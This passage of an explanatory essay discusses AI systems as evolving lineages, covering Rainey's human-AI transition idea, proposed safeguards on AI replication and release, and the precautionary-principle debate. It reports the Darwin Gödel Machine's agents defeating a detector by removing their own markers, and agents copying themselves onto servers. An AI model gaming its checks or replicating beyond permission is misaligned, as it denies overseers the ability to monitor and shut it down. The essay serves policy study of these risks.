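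The biologist Paul Rainey offers a different comparison, in which people and AI become parts of one organism instead of controlling or fighting each other. The ancestors of complex cells arose when one microbe came to live inside another and the two began to reproduce together. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) considers whether humanity could undergo a similar transition. Biologists would recognize one by the appearance of a new unit on which selection acts, so combinations of people and AI would have to reproduce and compete as wholes. Heavy reliance on AI would not be enough. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, Rainey and Michael Hochberg argue that humans and AI could one day function as a single "evolutionary individual", an idea that is still speculative. At present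 people can change their AI assistant in a few minutes, and children do not inherit one from their parents, so the two are a long way from reproducing together.

### Proposed safeguards

According to the abstract in The Living Library, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose complete central control of AI reproduction, treating variants of a model as genetic material, and changing selection pressures so that they no longer favour deception. Hendrycks proposes carefully designing AI systems' motivations, constraining their actions, and creating institutions that reward cooperation.

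The three scientists' argument about many selectors implies that complete control of models whose weights are already public would be very hard. The containment example suggests that complete control may not always be necessary. The case for strict rules is strongest before an agent escapes, when its developer can still prevent it from replicating by refusing it access to new computers.

Rana and Singh argue that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios until someone defines measurable thresholds for it. Existing rules mostly concern a model's abilities, intended use and oversight. Rana and Singh would add an assessment of whether the whole system, including its memory and tools, can become a lineage. They give the example of Continual Harness, in which an agent refines its own prompts, skills and memory during a continuous run. An assessment of the underlying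 model alone would miss those changes.

Their assessment covers the five properties of an evolutionary loop listed near the beginning. Some of the experiments described earlier had several of these, but none combined all five outside an arrangement that researchers controlled:

| Property | Darwin Gödel Machine | Palisade's self-copying agents | Hintze's small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creates new instances by itself | No, an outer program runs them | Yes, on prepared servers | No, Hintze's software runs them |
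| Passes on its features | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Produces variation | Yes | Not tested | Yes |
| Faces selection | Yes, from a benchmark | Not tested | Yes, from limited computing |
| Has access to an outside environment | Restricted | Yes | No |

The table also shows why counting properties would be a poor way to measure risk. A system that lacks only the ability to start new instances may need just one software permission to gain it, whereas a worm that lacks useful variation may never acquire it.

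For powerful agents, Rana and Singh would require developers to record where each version's prompts, memories, tools and model components came from. They would also set conditions for release. An agent could not acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. It would run in an isolated environment, and a separate system would record its riskier actions. Each approved version would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke. Before release, testers would check that the agent still accepted shutdown in unfamiliar situations.

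Several of these conditions address failures that have already happened. For example, an independent record of tool use would have stopped the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents from defeating the detector by removing their own markers. However, the conditions are mostly prohibitions, and Rana and Singh do not say how much inherited change or selection would be too much. Revoking a signature also works only on computers that check for one, so a person who had copied an agent's weights and code could run it on a computer that does not.

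Müller and colleagues use the precautionary principle to argue for immediate regulation. They think governments should prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, and they find it alarming that their intuitions agree with Hendrycks's. The agreement would be stronger evidence if it were independent, but they cite Hendrycks's paper to support their argument about breeding. Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm. Opposition to nuclear power prolonged the burning of fossil fuels, and some countries suspended a COVID-19 vaccine over blood clots although the disease caused far more of them.

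The disagreement affects policy less than one might expect. Müller and colleagues quote the 1992 Rio Declaration's version of the precautionary principle, which calls for "cost-effective measures", so it too allows governments to consider what a rule would cost. Boudry supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents, because these could cause havoc after a few million generations of competition and selection. It is harder to say whether governments should also restrict evolutionary methods inside laboratories, where people still control the copying and a ban would prevent useful work such as the search for faster algorithms.
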